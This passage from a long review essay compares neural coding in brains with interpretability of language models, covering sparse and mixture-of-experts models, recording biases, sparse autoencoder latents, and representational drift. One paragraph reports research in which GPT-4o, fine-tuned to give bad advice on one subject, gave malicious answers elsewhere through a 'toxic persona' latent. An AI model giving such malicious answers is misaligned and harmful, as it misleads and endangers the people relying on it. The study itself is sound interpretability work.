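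Some units in these circuits were monosemantic across all the training data, but others weren't. In circuits for harder tasks, Gao and colleagues found concepts spread over several units that also did other things, though much less so than in dense models. The method also needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as a dense model of similar ability, and the researchers don't expect it to produce a leading model. In July 2026, the follow-up *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* reported that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights can be explained individually, far more than in the dense model Pythia-70M.

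Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, tested whether a network with more units, but no more weights, would have less interference. They trained a small dense network and split each unit into two or four, dividing its inputs between the new units so that no two shared an input. They then removed the smallest weights to keep the total constant and continued training. In one test the network had to recognize whether any of eight groups of four inputs was fully switched on. Eight dense units reached 78.7% accuracy. Accuracy rose to 99.4% when the researchers split the units so that each group's inputs stayed together, and to 88.7% when they split them at random.

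Random splits worked better on images, where they did about as well as splits based on estimated features. Kong and colleagues take this as evidence that reducing collisions matters more than assigning each feature to the right unit. In the test with groups of inputs, a random split makes collisions unlikely. If it gives each of two new units half of the inputs, the chance that all eight inputs of two groups land in the same new unit is 2 × (1/2)⁸, or 1 in 128. But the chance that one group's four inputs stay together is only 1 in 8. With eight original units split independently, there is about a one in three chance that no new unit receives the whole group, which may explain why the random split fell short in that test.

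On images, the researchers had to guess the features from the network's weights, so the tie may only show that their guesses were poor. All of these results came from small networks, and the gains shrank as the original network got wider, unless the task also became more demanding. Earlier, *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) used sparse weights to offset the extra computation required by additional units, but performance fell substantially.

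### Paying only for the units in use

Mixture-of-experts models come closer to a brain's economy because they run only part of each layer. Each layer contains many separate blocks of units, called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each word or word fragment. Qwen3-30B-A3B, an openly available model from Alibaba, runs about 6% of its experts at a time.

In 2022 Elhage and colleagues predicted that mixture-of-experts models would have less superposition. They argued that networks are limited by computation rather than by the number of units. In a dense network, a rarely active unit uses as much computation as any other, so having one unit represent several rare features saves computation. If a network computed only its active units, it could split a polysemantic unit into one unit per feature without using more computation. Mixture-of-experts models come close to this, but they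 skip whole blocks of units rather than single units.

Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, tested the prediction in toy models that stored 100 features in 20 dimensions in total. They divided the dimensions among 4, 10 or 20 experts and kept the fraction in use roughly constant. With more experts, each dimension carried fewer features. A dense model still reconstructed the features more accurately, but the gap narrowed as the number of experts grew. They call this greater monosemanticity, but they measured how much feature directions overlap and did not test whether those directions line up with single units.

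Herbst and colleagues applied the test to 12 trained language models. For each of 58 concepts, such as parts of speech and kinds of code, they followed Gurnee and colleagues in looking for the units whose activity best predicted whether the concept was present. A single unit in a mixture-of-experts model often predicted the concept almost perfectly, while single units in dense models did much worse. OLMoE-1B-7B, which has 7 billion parameters and uses about 1 billion at a time, beat a dense model from the same family that uses all of its 7 billion. Mixtral, which runs a quarter of its experts, scored lower than models that run a smaller fraction.

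This supports the prediction but probably overstates the difference. The researchers tested each expert only on the words that the router had sent to it, so the words were already partly sorted. The samples began with equal numbers of examples with and without the concept, but routing can undo that balance. If 90% of an expert's words contain the concept, a classifier that always answers "yes" gets 0.95 out of 1 on the measure they used. They also chose the best expert for each concept, which gives a model with many experts more chances to succeed. A unit that detects a concept well may still respond to other things in text that the tested concepts didn't cover. *Explaining the Roles of Experts in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs for Personalization* (2026) found a similar gap for personalized features, but it used the same kind of test and so shares some of these weaknesses.

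Whole experts are harder to label than their units. Herbst and colleagues describe them as specialists in narrow jobs, such as closing brackets in the typesetting language LaTeX. But *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* (Ye, Yuan and Sharkey, 2026) finds that single experts respond to unrelated things, and that the sequence of experts a word passes through is much more specific. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, colons took visibly different paths depending on whether they introduced a list, separated hours from minutes or marked a data type in Python code. Each router's choice is coarse, but the choices in many layers together identify a meaning, much as three polysemantic units together identified "social security". The two findings can both hold, because an expert may do one main job and still process other words.

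### Differences in kind and in degree

The link between activity and energy use differs in kind between a brain and a dense network. Every spike uses energy, but a dense network does the same arithmetic whatever its units do. Mixture-of-experts models narrow this gap and are now common. Ye and colleagues report that all ten of the top-ranked models with published designs were of this type. Neurons and ReLU units cannot have negative activity, but gated units can, which is another difference in kind. Noise differs so much in size that this is almost a difference in kind too. It determines how many levels a neuron can signal but barely affects a trained network while it runs.

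The other pressures on brains and trained networks differ only in degree. Both have a limited number of units, and many features are usually absent from their inputs. Both also limit connections. Weight decay only shrinks a network's connections, but weight-sparse models come closer to a brain by removing most of them.

| Pressure | Difference | Direction in which it moves a unit |
|---|---|---|
| cost of activity | kind, for dense networks | towards one feature if units are plentiful, towards several if they are scarce and features are rare |
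| no negative activity | kind, for gated units | towards one |
| noise | nearly kind | towards less overlap between features, but sometimes towards spreading each feature over more units |
| limited number of units | degree | towards several |
| rare features | degree | towards several |
| few connections | degree | towards one |
| weight decay | found only in networks, though synapses have costs too | no clear direction |

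The pressures that act only on brains mostly favour fewer features per neuron, while those that brains share with trained networks mostly favour more. The balance between them in a cortical area therefore depends on how many features the area has to represent per neuron, a ratio that nobody has measured. The need to save energy makes neurons that represent a single feature more likely only where that ratio is low.

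## Silent and unrecorded neurons, and what sampling hides in networks

Researchers would need a representative sample of a cortical area's neurons to count how many features it represents per neuron, but every recording method favours some neurons over others. The support for the neuron doctrine or the population doctrine therefore depends partly on the recording method. Researchers can record every unit in an artificial network, but a poor choice of inputs can still hide what a unit responds to.

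### How an electrode selects neurons

An electrode in the brain picks up the voltage changes that nearby cells cause when they spike. Several cells usually contribute to the same signal, so researchers use spike sorting, in which software groups spikes by waveform shape and treats each group as one cell. Recordings made this way miss cells that never fire, cells that fire too rarely for the software to identify their waveforms, and small or distant cells whose spikes can't be distinguished from noise.

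Recordings seem to miss many neurons. According to *Past, present and future of spike sorting techniques*, an electrode in the rat hippocampus can pick up cells as far as 50 micrometres away, and a sphere of that radius should contain about a hundred cells. Researchers who record with a single channel generally report fewer than ten. Some of the missing cells may be silent neurons, which fire too rarely for anyone to notice or identify them, and the electrode may also damage tissue on its way in. Doubling the detection distance would multiply the expected number of cells by eight. Some researchers have reported cells more than 100 micrometres away, but *Validating silicon polytrodes with paired juxtacellular recordings* found no large spike farther than 48 micrometres from its cell, which supports the smaller sphere.

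In 2006 Shy Shoham, Daniel O'Connor and Ronen Segev asked whether neuroscience has a "dark matter" problem, by analogy with the unseen matter in the universe. In *Logarithmically scaled, gamma distributed neuronal spiking*, Levenstein and Okun (2022) credit them with suggesting that over 90% of cortical neurons are silent, but conclude that the problem is a "non-problem". Levenstein and Okun's best evidence comes from juxtacellular recording, in which a researcher places a glass pipette against a single cell and so knows the cell is there even if it doesn't fire. In recordings of this kind that O'Connor later led in the whisker area of mouse cortex, only 14 of 106 cells fired less than once every 100 seconds.

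Levenstein and Okun estimate from these data that about 15% of the neurons in a column of mouse sensory cortex are silent, 25% fire between 0.01 and 1 times a second, and 25% fire more than 10 times a second. Most of the missing cells would then fire slowly rather than be silent. Their spikes may already be in the recordings, among those the software can't assign to any cell.

This reassurance doesn't extend to the whole brain. *Sparse activity of identified dentate granule cells during spatial exploration* reports juxtacellular recordings from the dentate gyrus, part of the hippocampus, in exploring rats. Of the 190 recordings, 163 came from silent neurons. The silent cells the researchers tested spiked readily in response to injected current, so they were healthy. Silence can also depend on the animal's state, since some neurons that are silent in awake animals fire under anaesthesia.

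### Searching for cells that respond

For decades, experimenters lowered a single metal electrode slowly through the cortex until they heard a cell firing. In *What is the other 85% of V1 doing?*, a talk based on a 2004 book chapter with David Field, Olshausen estimated how many cells this method had missed in V1, the first visual area of the cortex. Experimenters missed 5 to 10% of the cells because their spikes were small, another 5 to 10% because they didn't respond to the stimuli, and 50 to 60% because they fired too slowly. Allowing for some overlap, Olshausen estimated that researchers had adequately sampled at most 40% of the cells. Standard models explained 30 to 40% of the variation in those cells' responses. Multiplying the two figures gives 12 to 16%, which leaves about 85% of what V1 does unexplained.

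The calculation is rough, and it assumes that the recorded cells reveal nothing about the rest. But the bias towards fast cells is easy to reproduce. Suppose firing rates follow an exponential distribution with an average of 1 spike per second, and an experimenter notices only cells that fire faster than this average. The experimenter will find 37% of the cells and measure an average rate of 2 spikes per second.

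Experimenters also used a search stimulus, such as a moving bar or a face, and stopped searching when a cell responded to it. *More than expected*, a paper on recordings from the monkey's visual thalamus, cites the argument that this method selects the cells the experimenter prefers. Face patches, which are small regions of the monkey's visual cortex with many face-selective cells, give some idea of the effect. *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex* reports lower percentages of face-selective cells there with modern probes than earlier studies found with single electrodes. The researchers think this is probably because the probes pick up many nearby neurons, including smaller ones.

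Searching for neurons with a stimulus therefore makes specialists seem more common than they are, which favours the neuron doctrine. Missing slow-firing cells probably has the opposite effect, because a cell that responds to very few things will usually fire rarely.

### Electrodes and imaging in the same areas

Calcium imaging avoids some of these biases. Calcium enters a neuron when it spikes, and researchers can breed mice whose neurons make a protein that glows in response. A microscope then shows every cell that contains the protein, active or not. In *Reconciling functional differences in populations of neurons recorded with two-photon imaging*, Siegle, Ledochowitsch and colleagues (2021) compared electrode recordings of 11,030 neurons with calcium imaging of 41,578, across five visual areas of the mouse cortex. The mice watched the same patterns, photographs and films.

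Electrode recordings and calcium imaging showed similar stimulus preferences, but electrodes detected a larger share of responsive neurons for every type of stimulus, and the responsive neurons looked more selective in imaging. Calcium signals explain much of the difference in selectivity, because a burst of spikes produces a disproportionately large signal and a lone spike often produces nothing detectable. A neuron that fires a burst for its preferred stimulus and single spikes for others will therefore look more selective in imaging than it is. When Siegle and colleagues converted the electrode data into simulated calcium signals, the average distance between the two distributions of selectivity fell from 0.41 to 0.14, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely separate).

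The conversion barely changed the share of responsive neurons, so the difference in responsiveness had another source. Siegle and colleagues estimated that their electrodes had detected about 42,000 of the roughly 90,000 excitatory neurons in each cubic millimetre of tissue. They could match the responsiveness of the electrode data by keeping only the most active 7 to 39% of the imaged neurons, depending on the area. The match also improved when they kept only the electrode units with no sign of contamination, which occurs when the software assigns one cell's spikes to another.

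Contamination matters for the debate about coding because it can make neurons appear to have mixed selectivity when they don't. If one cell responds only to gratings and its neighbour only to photographs, and the software merges them, the resulting unit responds to both. Contamination may also help to explain why imaging and electrode recordings gave different results when researchers grouped neurons by which of four types of stimulus they responded to reliably. In an earlier analysis of the imaging data alone, only about 10% of neurons responded to all four types, and the largest group responded to none. In the same analysis of the electrode data, about 40% of units responded to all four, and no units fell into the group that responded to none. Raising the electrode data's threshold for a reliable response from 25% to 40% of trials made the two sets of groups look much alike.

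Electrode recordings thus tend to over-represent neurons that respond to many things, and imaging tends to exaggerate specialization. However, the most active neurons in the imaging data were also the most selective, so we can't assume that active neurons are broadly tuned. Calcium signals amplify bursts, which may account for some of this pattern.

### Denser probes

Silicon probes have largely replaced single electrodes, and researchers insert them without searching for responsive cells. The standard Neuropixels probe is a thin shank with hundreds of recording sites, and it records from 384 of them at a time. In *Direct observation of the neural computations underlying a single decision*, it yielded 54 to 203 neurons per session in the monkey's parietal cortex. In *Neuropixels 1536 Channel Quad Base probe reveals brain-wide communication*, Chang, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026) recorded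 an average of 1,139 units per session in mice using two new probes with 1,536 channels each. When they discarded channels to imitate a standard probe, the average fell to 285.

These units were spread thinly across brain areas. On average, only five areas per recording had the 20 or more units that one analysis needed, compared with two for the imitated standard probe. The yield per electrode also remains low (*Optimal inter-electrode distances for maximizing single unit yield per electrode*, 2026). Two of the new probes, with 3,072 channels between them, identified about one unit for every three channels. Packing the recording sites more closely helps. In *Ultra high density Neuropixels probes improve detection and identification in neuronal recordings*, Ye, Shelton and colleagues (2025) placed them 6 micrometres apart and found more neurons, with better recordings of each.

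Recordings are still biased towards fast-firing cells, though less than they were. Levenstein and Okun found that the slower-firing half of the neurons produced 8.7% of the spikes in a large Neuropixels dataset, but 4.1% in the juxtacellular recordings. The recordings came from different parts of the cortex, but we would expect this gap if probes still miss the slowest cells.

### Too few stimuli

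A perfect probe would still miss a cell that never received its stimulus. If a cell responds to a fraction p of all stimuli, the chance that it responds to none of n stimuli chosen at random is (1 − p)ⁿ:

| Share of stimuli that the cell responds to | No response to 100 stimuli | No response to 1,000 | No response to 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | practically 0 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
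| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

Suppose a probe sits among 1,000 cells: 900 selective cells that each respond to 0.1% of stimuli, and 100 broadly tuned cells that each respond to 30%. After 100 stimuli, about 86 of the selective cells and nearly all of the broadly tuned ones will have responded at least once. Broadly tuned cells are a tenth of the population but more than half of the cells that responded. If spike sorting needs responses to at least two stimuli to identify a cell, only about four selective cells remain, and 96% of the sample is broadly tuned. This experiment would seem to support the population doctrine even though 90% of the cells were highly selective.

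Testing too few stimuli can also make a neuron with several meanings appear to have only one. Suppose a cell responds to ten unrelated things, each of which appears in 0.1% of stimuli, so that it responds to 1% overall. In a test of 100 stimuli, 58% of such cells that respond at all respond exactly once. For those cells, an experimenter would see one meaning and no sign of the other nine.

A single response is also weak evidence of how selective a cell is. If a cell responds to one stimulus out of 100, the 95% confidence interval for the share of stimuli it responds to runs from one in 4,000 to one in 18. Estimates of how many things a concept cell responds to are subject to this uncertainty.

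Testing more stimuli helps only up to a point, because there are too many to try. Olshausen's example is an 8-by-8-pixel patch with 64 grey levels, which allows 2³⁸⁴ possible images, more than 10¹⁰⁰.

### What remains when every unit is visible

Complete recording of an artificial network, the first advantage on Olah's list, removes every problem caused by the recording instrument. No spikes go missing, the software can't merge two units, and a unit that never becomes active still appears in the data as a row of zeros. Apparent superposition also can't result from having recorded only some of the units.

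But researchers still have to choose inputs. Llama 3.1 8B reads text as tokens, which are words or word fragments, from a list of about 128,000, so ten tokens can form about 10⁵¹ sequences. Researchers run a sample of text through the model and look at what activates each unit or latent, so the earlier calculation for rare stimuli applies here too. A feature that occurs once in ten million tokens will be absent from 82% of samples of two million tokens.

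Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, studied SAEs from Gemma Scope, a collection that Google trained on its Gemma 2 language models. They kept a latent only if it fired on at least 15 passages in a sample of about two million tokens, which on average requires firing about once every 133,000 tokens. They also dropped latents that often stopped firing when they shortened the passages. Together the two rules excluded 51% of the latents in SAEs with 65,000 latents and 79% in those with a million. The figures don't separate rare latents from those that needed more context, but they show how much of a large SAE can fall outside a standard test.

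Some of the latents that passed also failed to fire on text that should have activated them. Tian and colleagues had a language model write new passages similar to those that activated a latent, and counted how often the latent fired on them. Of 1,347 latents that scored at least 0.9 out of 1 for interpretability, 82 fired on half of the new passages or fewer, including 23 that fired on a fifth or fewer. Human judges rated 79% of the passages that had failed to activate a latent as indistinguishable from its real examples. They rated 83% of the real examples the same way, so the new passages were probably not at fault. One known cause is that a latent for a broad topic, such as mathematics, stays silent when a latent for a narrower one, such as algebra, fires instead.

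Most interpretable latents did well on this test. But a list of clean examples of a latent firing doesn't show when it fails to fire, and a researcher who relied on a latent to detect harmful requests might miss some of them. Adding latents can capture rarer features, but average sensitivity fell as SAEs grew.

### Why the top examples mislead

Researchers usually label a unit by reading the inputs that activate it most strongly. This method resembles the early physiologists' search for the best stimulus for each cell, and has a similar defect. In 2021, Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues examined BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, and found that random directions had top examples about as coherent as those of trained units. They also found that a unit whose top sentences shared one theme in one collection of text could have a different theme in another.

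A meaningless direction can look meaningful if one reads only the inputs that activate it most strongly. Suppose a layer of 4,096 units represents 10,000 features in random directions, and each input contains exactly one feature, at strength 1. Another random direction will have an overlap of about 0.016 with a typical feature, but about 0.06 with the feature it overlaps most. In a million inputs, about a hundred contain that feature, and those hundred activate the direction most strongly. Anyone who reads them will see one clear theme, even though about 270 features activate the direction at least half as strongly as that one does.

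Real inputs contain many features at once, which makes the list less clear, but picking the highest values out of a very large sample still isolates whichever feature happens to fit best. Researchers can guard against this by reading examples from the whole range of activity, using several collections of text, and scoring random directions in the same way for comparison. None of these steps shows that the model uses the feature. Shi and colleagues point out that showing this requires an intervention.

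### Dead latents and unexplained activity

Some latents never fire. They look like silent neurons but have a different cause. If training changes a latent so much that no input activates it, the latent no longer affects the reconstruction, so training can't adjust it further and it stays dead. In 2024 Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents could die this way without countermeasures. They added a term to the loss that uses dead latents to model the remaining error, and in their SAE with 16 million latents only 7% were dead.

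A dead latent is a flaw in the SAE and isn't evidence about the model, whereas a silent neuron may respond to a stimulus that nobody has presented. In practice, a dead latent can be hard to distinguish from one that rarely fires. A latent that fires on average once per 100 million tokens has about a 90% chance of never firing in a sample of 10 million.

SAEs also leave part of a model's activity unexplained, and interpretability researchers call this remainder "dark matter" too. Shoham and colleagues used the term for cells that nobody could detect, but in a network researchers can record all of the activity and measure exactly how much of it the SAE fails to reconstruct. Olshausen's estimate was the share of cells sampled times the share of their responses explained. Complete recording raises the first share to 100%, but the second can still be low. GPT-4 performed much worse when Gao and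 colleagues replaced some of its activity with their SAE's reconstruction, which shows that the model uses the unexplained remainder.

Rare features probably make up some of what an SAE misses. If a feature of strength s is present with probability p, leaving it out adds about p·s² to the average squared error. A feature of strength 1 that occurs once in a million tokens adds 0.000001, while one of strength 0.1 that occurs once in ten tokens adds 0.001, a thousand times as much. An SAE with a limited number of latents will therefore use them on common features, even weak ones, and omit the rare ones. The curved surfaces that Goodfire studied may account for another part, since a few straight directions can only approximate a curve.

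Evidence also suggests that missing latents don't fully explain an SAE's error. Joshua Engels and colleagues reported in 2024 that a linear formula applied to the model's original activity could predict about half of the error, and over 90% of the variation in its size. Larger SAEs mostly had high error on the same passages as smaller ones, so adding latents may not be enough to explain the rest.

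## Whether a unit keeps its meaning over time

Neuroscientists usually record from a cell for a few hours on one day. Many assumed that a cell tuned to a place or a smell would still be tuned to it a month later, as long as the animal behaved the same way. When new methods let researchers follow the same cells for weeks, they found that many cells lost their tuning or acquired a different one over days or weeks, even though behaviour stayed the same. This is called representational drift. It is a problem for the neuron doctrine, because a cell whose tuning doesn't last can't be where an animal keeps a lasting memory.

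### Following the same cells for weeks

The hippocampus provided the first evidence from large numbers of cells. In a study published in 2013, researchers fixed tiny microscopes to the skulls of four mice and imaged 515 to 1,040 cells in each while the animals ran along a familiar track. Only about 3% of the cells were active in all ten sessions over 45 days. A cell with a place field (a stretch of track where it reliably fired) in one session had about a 25% chance of having one five days later, and about a 15% chance after 30 days. When a cell had a field in both sessions, the field was usually in the same spot, so these cells dropped in and out of the code without changing their meaning. Other experiments found less stability. *The representation of context in mouse hippocampus is preserved despite neural drift* cites studies in which most cells changed their firing rates or the location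 of their fields within days, although a minority kept their tuning for months.

Driscoll, Pettit and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic reorganization of neuronal activity patterns in parietal cortex*, imaged neurons for a month in five mice that had learned to run through a virtual T-shaped maze. White or black walls at the start told the mice which way to turn at the end, and they performed almost perfectly throughout. The task seems to depend on the parietal cortex, because silencing it in other mice cut accuracy from about 85% to just above chance. On a given day, about 29% of the active neurons distinguished the two kinds of trial, but only about 2% of neurons did so on every day that the researchers could identify them.

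Driscoll and colleagues also built a model of each neuron that predicted its activity from the mouse's position, running and trial type, then tested whether a model fitted on one day still worked on another. Over 10 to 20 days, the models kept working for only about 7% of neurons. The population as a whole looked much the same every day, with a similar share of cells tuned to places in the maze and similar decoding accuracy.

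The largest changes were in the primary smell cortex. Schoonover, Ohashi and colleagues (*Representational drift in primary olfactory cortex*, 2020) used electrodes to follow 379 units in six mice for 32 days, presenting the same odours every eight days. Only 2.8% of the units had stable responses. The strength of a unit's response to an odour explained 52% of the variation in its response eight days later, but only 8% after 32 days. By the end, a linear classifier trained on the first day's activity performed close to chance.

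Such a result could arise if the software confused one cell with another. To rule this out, Schoonover and colleagues compared responses to two sets of odours within the same recordings, since losing track of cells would have affected both sets equally. The population's response turned by 0.4 degrees a day in activity space for odours that the mice smelled every day, and by 0.9 degrees a day for unfamiliar odours. Daily exposure slowed drift only while it lasted. Pairing an odour with an electric shock did not slow drift, although the mice kept trying to escape from that odour.

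A single neuron can be stable in one respect and unstable in another. Marks and Goard (2021), in *Stimulus-dependent representational drift in primary visual cortex*, imaged the first visual area of 12 mice about once a week for five to seven weeks, while the mice watched moving stripes (gratings) and a 30-second film. They measured each neuron's drift as (W − B)/(W + B), where W is the correlation between its responses within a session and B is the correlation between sessions. A perfectly stable neuron scores 0, and one with W = 0.6 and B = 0.3 scores 0.33.

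Responses to the film drifted more than responses to gratings, even in neurons that responded to both. About 73% of the separate bursts of response to gratings kept their strength over the weeks, compared with 54% for the film. About 96% of the neurons tuned to orientation still preferred the same one of the 12 orientations tested, or an adjacent one. The difference between film and gratings was small or absent in three mice. The film's complexity doesn't seem to be the cause, because responses to scrambled versions drifted about as much. Marks and Goard suggest that neurons with the same preferred orientation are strongly connected and so may stabilize each other, while groups of neurons driven by a film probably don't. The orientation-tuned cells that strongly supported the neuron doctrine may therefore be unusually stable.

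### Drift or a change in behaviour?

Some apparent drift comes from changes in the animal's behavior. Suppose a cell fires at 5 spikes per second during a film and adds another 5 when the mouse runs. If the mouse sits still during the first showing and runs during the second, the cell's rate doubles, even though its tuning to the film and to running hasn't changed.

Sadeh and Clopath (2022), in *Contribution of behavioural variability to representational drift*, looked for this effect in public recordings from the visual systems of mice that had watched the same film in two blocks more than an hour apart. The population's activity differed most between showings where the mouse's pupil size, a sign of arousal, had changed most. In mice whose behaviour barely changed between the blocks, the activity stayed fairly stable, so the passage of time alone had little effect.

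But their data cover only hours, and behaviour explains drift over weeks less well. Arousal mostly fluctuates around an average, so its effects should not build up, whereas responses in the smell cortex grew less similar with every interval. Marks and Goard tracked pupil size in four mice and found no clear link to drift. The mice also saw the gratings and the film in the same sessions, so a general change in arousal would not easily explain why responses to the film drifted more. A steady trend, such as mice losing interest in a film over seven weeks, could still build up, and pupil size might not reveal it.

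### Stable activity in motor cortex

Monkeys can repeat a learned movement for years, which makes motor cortex a good place to look for stable neural activity. In *Long-term stability of cortical population dynamics underlying consistent behavior*, Gallego, Perich and colleagues (2020) recorded from electrodes implanted in six monkeys as they reached for targets. The activity at each electrode changed greatly over the recordings, which spanned up to two years.

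The researchers reduced each day's activity from about a hundred neurons to between 8 and 15 dimensions, depending on the brain area, then looked for the linear transformation that best matched one day's paths through this space to another's. After this alignment, activity in one monkey's motor cortex was 93% as similar between days as within a day, compared with only 38% without it. A decoder trained on one day predicted hand movements almost as well on other days, provided the activity was aligned first.

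The alignment could have failed, since the match between days became much worse when the researchers distorted the activity with a nonlinear function. Its success doesn't show that the monkeys' cells drifted, because much of the change between days came from electrodes picking up different cells. The researchers also worked out a new alignment for each pair of days. If the cells in a monkey's brain did change their tuning, the areas that receive their signals would have to make a similar adjustment.

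### How a reader can keep up

A decoder with fixed weights can still work after many neurons lose their tuning, but it tolerates fewer reversals. Suppose 100 neurons each contribute an average of +1 to a total when the correct turn is left and −1 when it is right, with independent noise that has a standard deviation of 5. The total then averages +100 or −100, with a standard deviation of 50, and its sign gives the correct turn about 98% of the time. If 60 of the neurons lose their tuning, the average shrinks to ±40 and accuracy falls to 79%. If those 60 neurons instead reverse their preferences, the average changes sign and accuracy falls to 34%, which is worse than guessing. In the maze experiment, only about 5% of cells reversed their preference, so a decoder from one day worked above chance on later days.

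Changes can also cancel. If a reader adds the activity of neurons A and B, its output stays the same when A falls by 0.3 and B rises by 0.3. Neuroscientists call such directions of change the reader's null space. With many neurons, most directions are close to null for any one reader. In a population of 100, a random direction typically has an overlap of about 0.1 with the reader's weights. This protects the reader from each small change, but random changes in tuning still add up.

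Rule, Loback and colleagues used the maze recordings to find out how much of the drift falls in the null space (*Stable task information from an unstable neural population*, 2020). They trained linear decoders for the mouse's position, speed and direction of view. Decoders trained on a single day did worse the further the test day was from the training day. A single decoder fitted to all the days together did better than it would have if the drift were random, but worse than a new decoder for each day. So most of the drift did not harm a well-chosen decoder, but some did.

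The reader would then need to adjust. Rule and colleagues found that changing its weights by roughly 12 to 25% per session was enough to match the daily decoders. They also tested a simple learning rule that a synapse could plausibly follow, in which each weight changes in proportion to its input and to the reader's latest error. This rule tracked the drift over many days, but it needs an error signal, which an animal gets only if it keeps practising the task or can check its reading some other way.

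Drift could be easier for a downstream area to handle if it preserved the geometry of the code (the distances between its activity patterns). *Representational drift in the mouse visual cortex* (Deitch, Rubin and Ziv, 2021) reports that it did so across six visual areas, where cells mostly changed how strongly they fired. *Representations in human primary visual cortex drift over time* (2023) reports the same for people's first visual area. But Schoonover and colleagues found that in the smell cortex the geometry drifted too, at least for odours that differ greatly from one another, so preserved geometry can't be the general explanation for stable behaviour.

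### Possible causes

Experience can slow drift in one brain area and speed it up in another. Frequent exposure to an odour slowed drift in the smell cortex. In *Visual experience has opposing influences on the quality of stimulus representation*, mice that spent eight days in the dark had more stable orientation preferences in the visual cortex than mice that did not, which suggests that ordinary seeing causes some of the drift there.

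Drift in one area may also come from its inputs. The olfactory bulb sends odour signals to the smell cortex. *Stability and flexibility of odor representations in the mouse olfactory bulb* reports fairly stable responses in bulb neurons imaged for up to six months. But the bulb also gains new neurons throughout a rodent's life. *Adult-neurogenesis allows for representational stability and flexibility in early olfactory system* uses a spiking network model to test whether these new cells could cause the drift in the smell cortex. A reviewer asked whether the model replaced all the cells of this type within 11 days, which would be unrealistic because real ones survive for much of an animal's life. In January 2026 neuroscientists still did not know how much of the drift arises in the smell cortex itself.

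Drift could also be a by-product of learning that never stops. Micou and O'Leary (2023), in *Representational drift as a window into neural and behavioural plasticity*, suggest that neurons keep applying a learning rule after the animal has learned the task, and note that artificial networks trained step by step predict such drift. Driscoll and colleagues found a possible benefit of continual change. When mice learned a new cue, the cells that responded to it were more likely than others to have responded to a familiar cue within the previous ten days, so new information seemed to enter the pool of cells that already carried the task.

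### When an artificial unit can change

A deployed language model's weights are usually frozen, so a unit gives the same activation for the same input a year later, apart from rounding. The unit may respond differently to the same word in two conversations because the earlier text is also part of the input. What a unit responds to can change only when someone trains the model further.

Features form quickly early in training. In 2025 Xuyang Ge and colleagues compared snapshots of language models from different stages of training. They used a crosscoder, a kind of SAE that reads activity from several versions of a model and gives each latent a separate direction in each. Most features began to form around one point in training, and more complex ones appeared later. A crosscoder latent can keep its meaning while its direction changes between snapshots, so a feature may persist even if different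 units come to represent it.

Fine-tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot or a specialised model, seems to alter a model's existing features more than it replaces them. Early comparisons with crosscoders found latents that appeared only in the chat model. In 2025 Julian Minder, Clément Dumas and colleagues showed that many of these latents in Google's Gemma 2 2B were artefacts of the penalty on latent strengths, which could shrink a latent's direction in the original model to zero even when that model already had the concept. When they replaced the penalty with a limit on the number of active latents, they found a more reliable set of chat-only latents, including ones for false information and for refusing requests.

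OpenAI researchers found a similar pattern that year. After they trained GPT-4o to give bad advice on a narrow subject, it gave malicious answers on unrelated subjects too, and a latent for a "toxic persona" became more active. Strengthening this latent in the original model produced malicious answers, and weakening it in the fine-tuned model reduced them. The model already had the feature before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning made the model use it more readily.

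### New random starts and refitted SAEs

Retraining a network from different random starting weights changes its units far more than fine-tuning does. In 2024 Wes Gurnee and colleagues compared five GPT-2 models that had different starting weights. They found that only 1 to 5% of units had counterparts in the other models that consistently responded to the same inputs. These units usually had a clear interpretation.

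Many SAE latents also have no counterpart when the SAE is retrained. In 2025 Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained SAEs on the same activity from the same model, changing only the SAE's seed. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on a layer of Llama 3 8B, only about 30% of latents recurred. SAEs trained with a penalty on the total strength of their latents' activity were more consistent across seeds than TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of latents active. Paulo and Belrose concluded that a set of latents is a useful way to break down a model's activity rather than a complete list of the features the model uses.

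The latents that didn't recur may still match real features. If a model had 440,000 equally useful features and each SAE learned a random subset of 131,000, two SAEs would share about 30% of their latents even if every latent were correct. Features that lie on curved surfaces can also produce mismatches. Suppose two SAEs each cover a circle with four evenly spaced directions, but one set is rotated 45 degrees from the other. Both cover the circle equally well, yet no latent in one has a similarity above 0.71 with any latent in the other. Some latents may also reflect the SAE's random initialization more than the model. This would fit the control experiment by Korznikov and colleagues (2026), reviewed by Shi and colleagues, in which barely trained SAEs scored close to fully trained ones. The 30% figure does not distinguish between these explanations.

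### How far the comparison with drift goes

Drift is a change in one system over time, whereas seed variation shows that one problem has several solutions. Each kind of change in an artificial network has a different counterpart in neuroscience:

| What happens | What changes | What stays the same | Nearest counterpart in neuroscience |
|---|---|---|---|
| fine-tuning | some of the weights' values | most of the model's abilities | drift, or learning a new task |
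| training from a new start | all the weights | task and data | the difference between two animals |
| refitting an SAE | the list of latents | every unit and activation | analysing one recording twice |

Fine-tuning resembles drift, but developers fine-tune a model to change its behaviour, while drift by definition leaves behaviour unchanged. A closer match would be a network that kept training on a task it had already mastered. If some changes to how it encodes features leave the loss unchanged, as rotations do in a network without a privileged basis, training noise could slowly move features between units without affecting performance.

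A mouse can perform a task for a month while most of the neurons involved change their tuning. This drift is evidence that single neurons don't carry lasting meanings, though a neuron may still carry a meaning on a given day. Drift also complicates a simple version of the population doctrine. A feature direction is a set of weights on neurons, and Rule and colleagues found that one fixed set could still recover the task variables across several days, but less accurately than weights fitted to each day. To stay fully accurate for longer, a brain area would need either a pattern that persists when the neurons change, as Gallego and colleagues propose, or a readout that keeps adjusting.

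Researchers can confirm that a unit detects French in one frozen model by silencing it, but a model trained on the same text from a different random seed may have no such unit. Claims about single units therefore hold for one model at a time, much as a claim about one neuron holds for one animal. Variation between SAEs refitted to the same model weakens the case for treating a particular latent as a carrier of meaning, unless the latent recurs or an intervention shows that the model uses it. This variation is not evidence about the model's units, which are identical each time.

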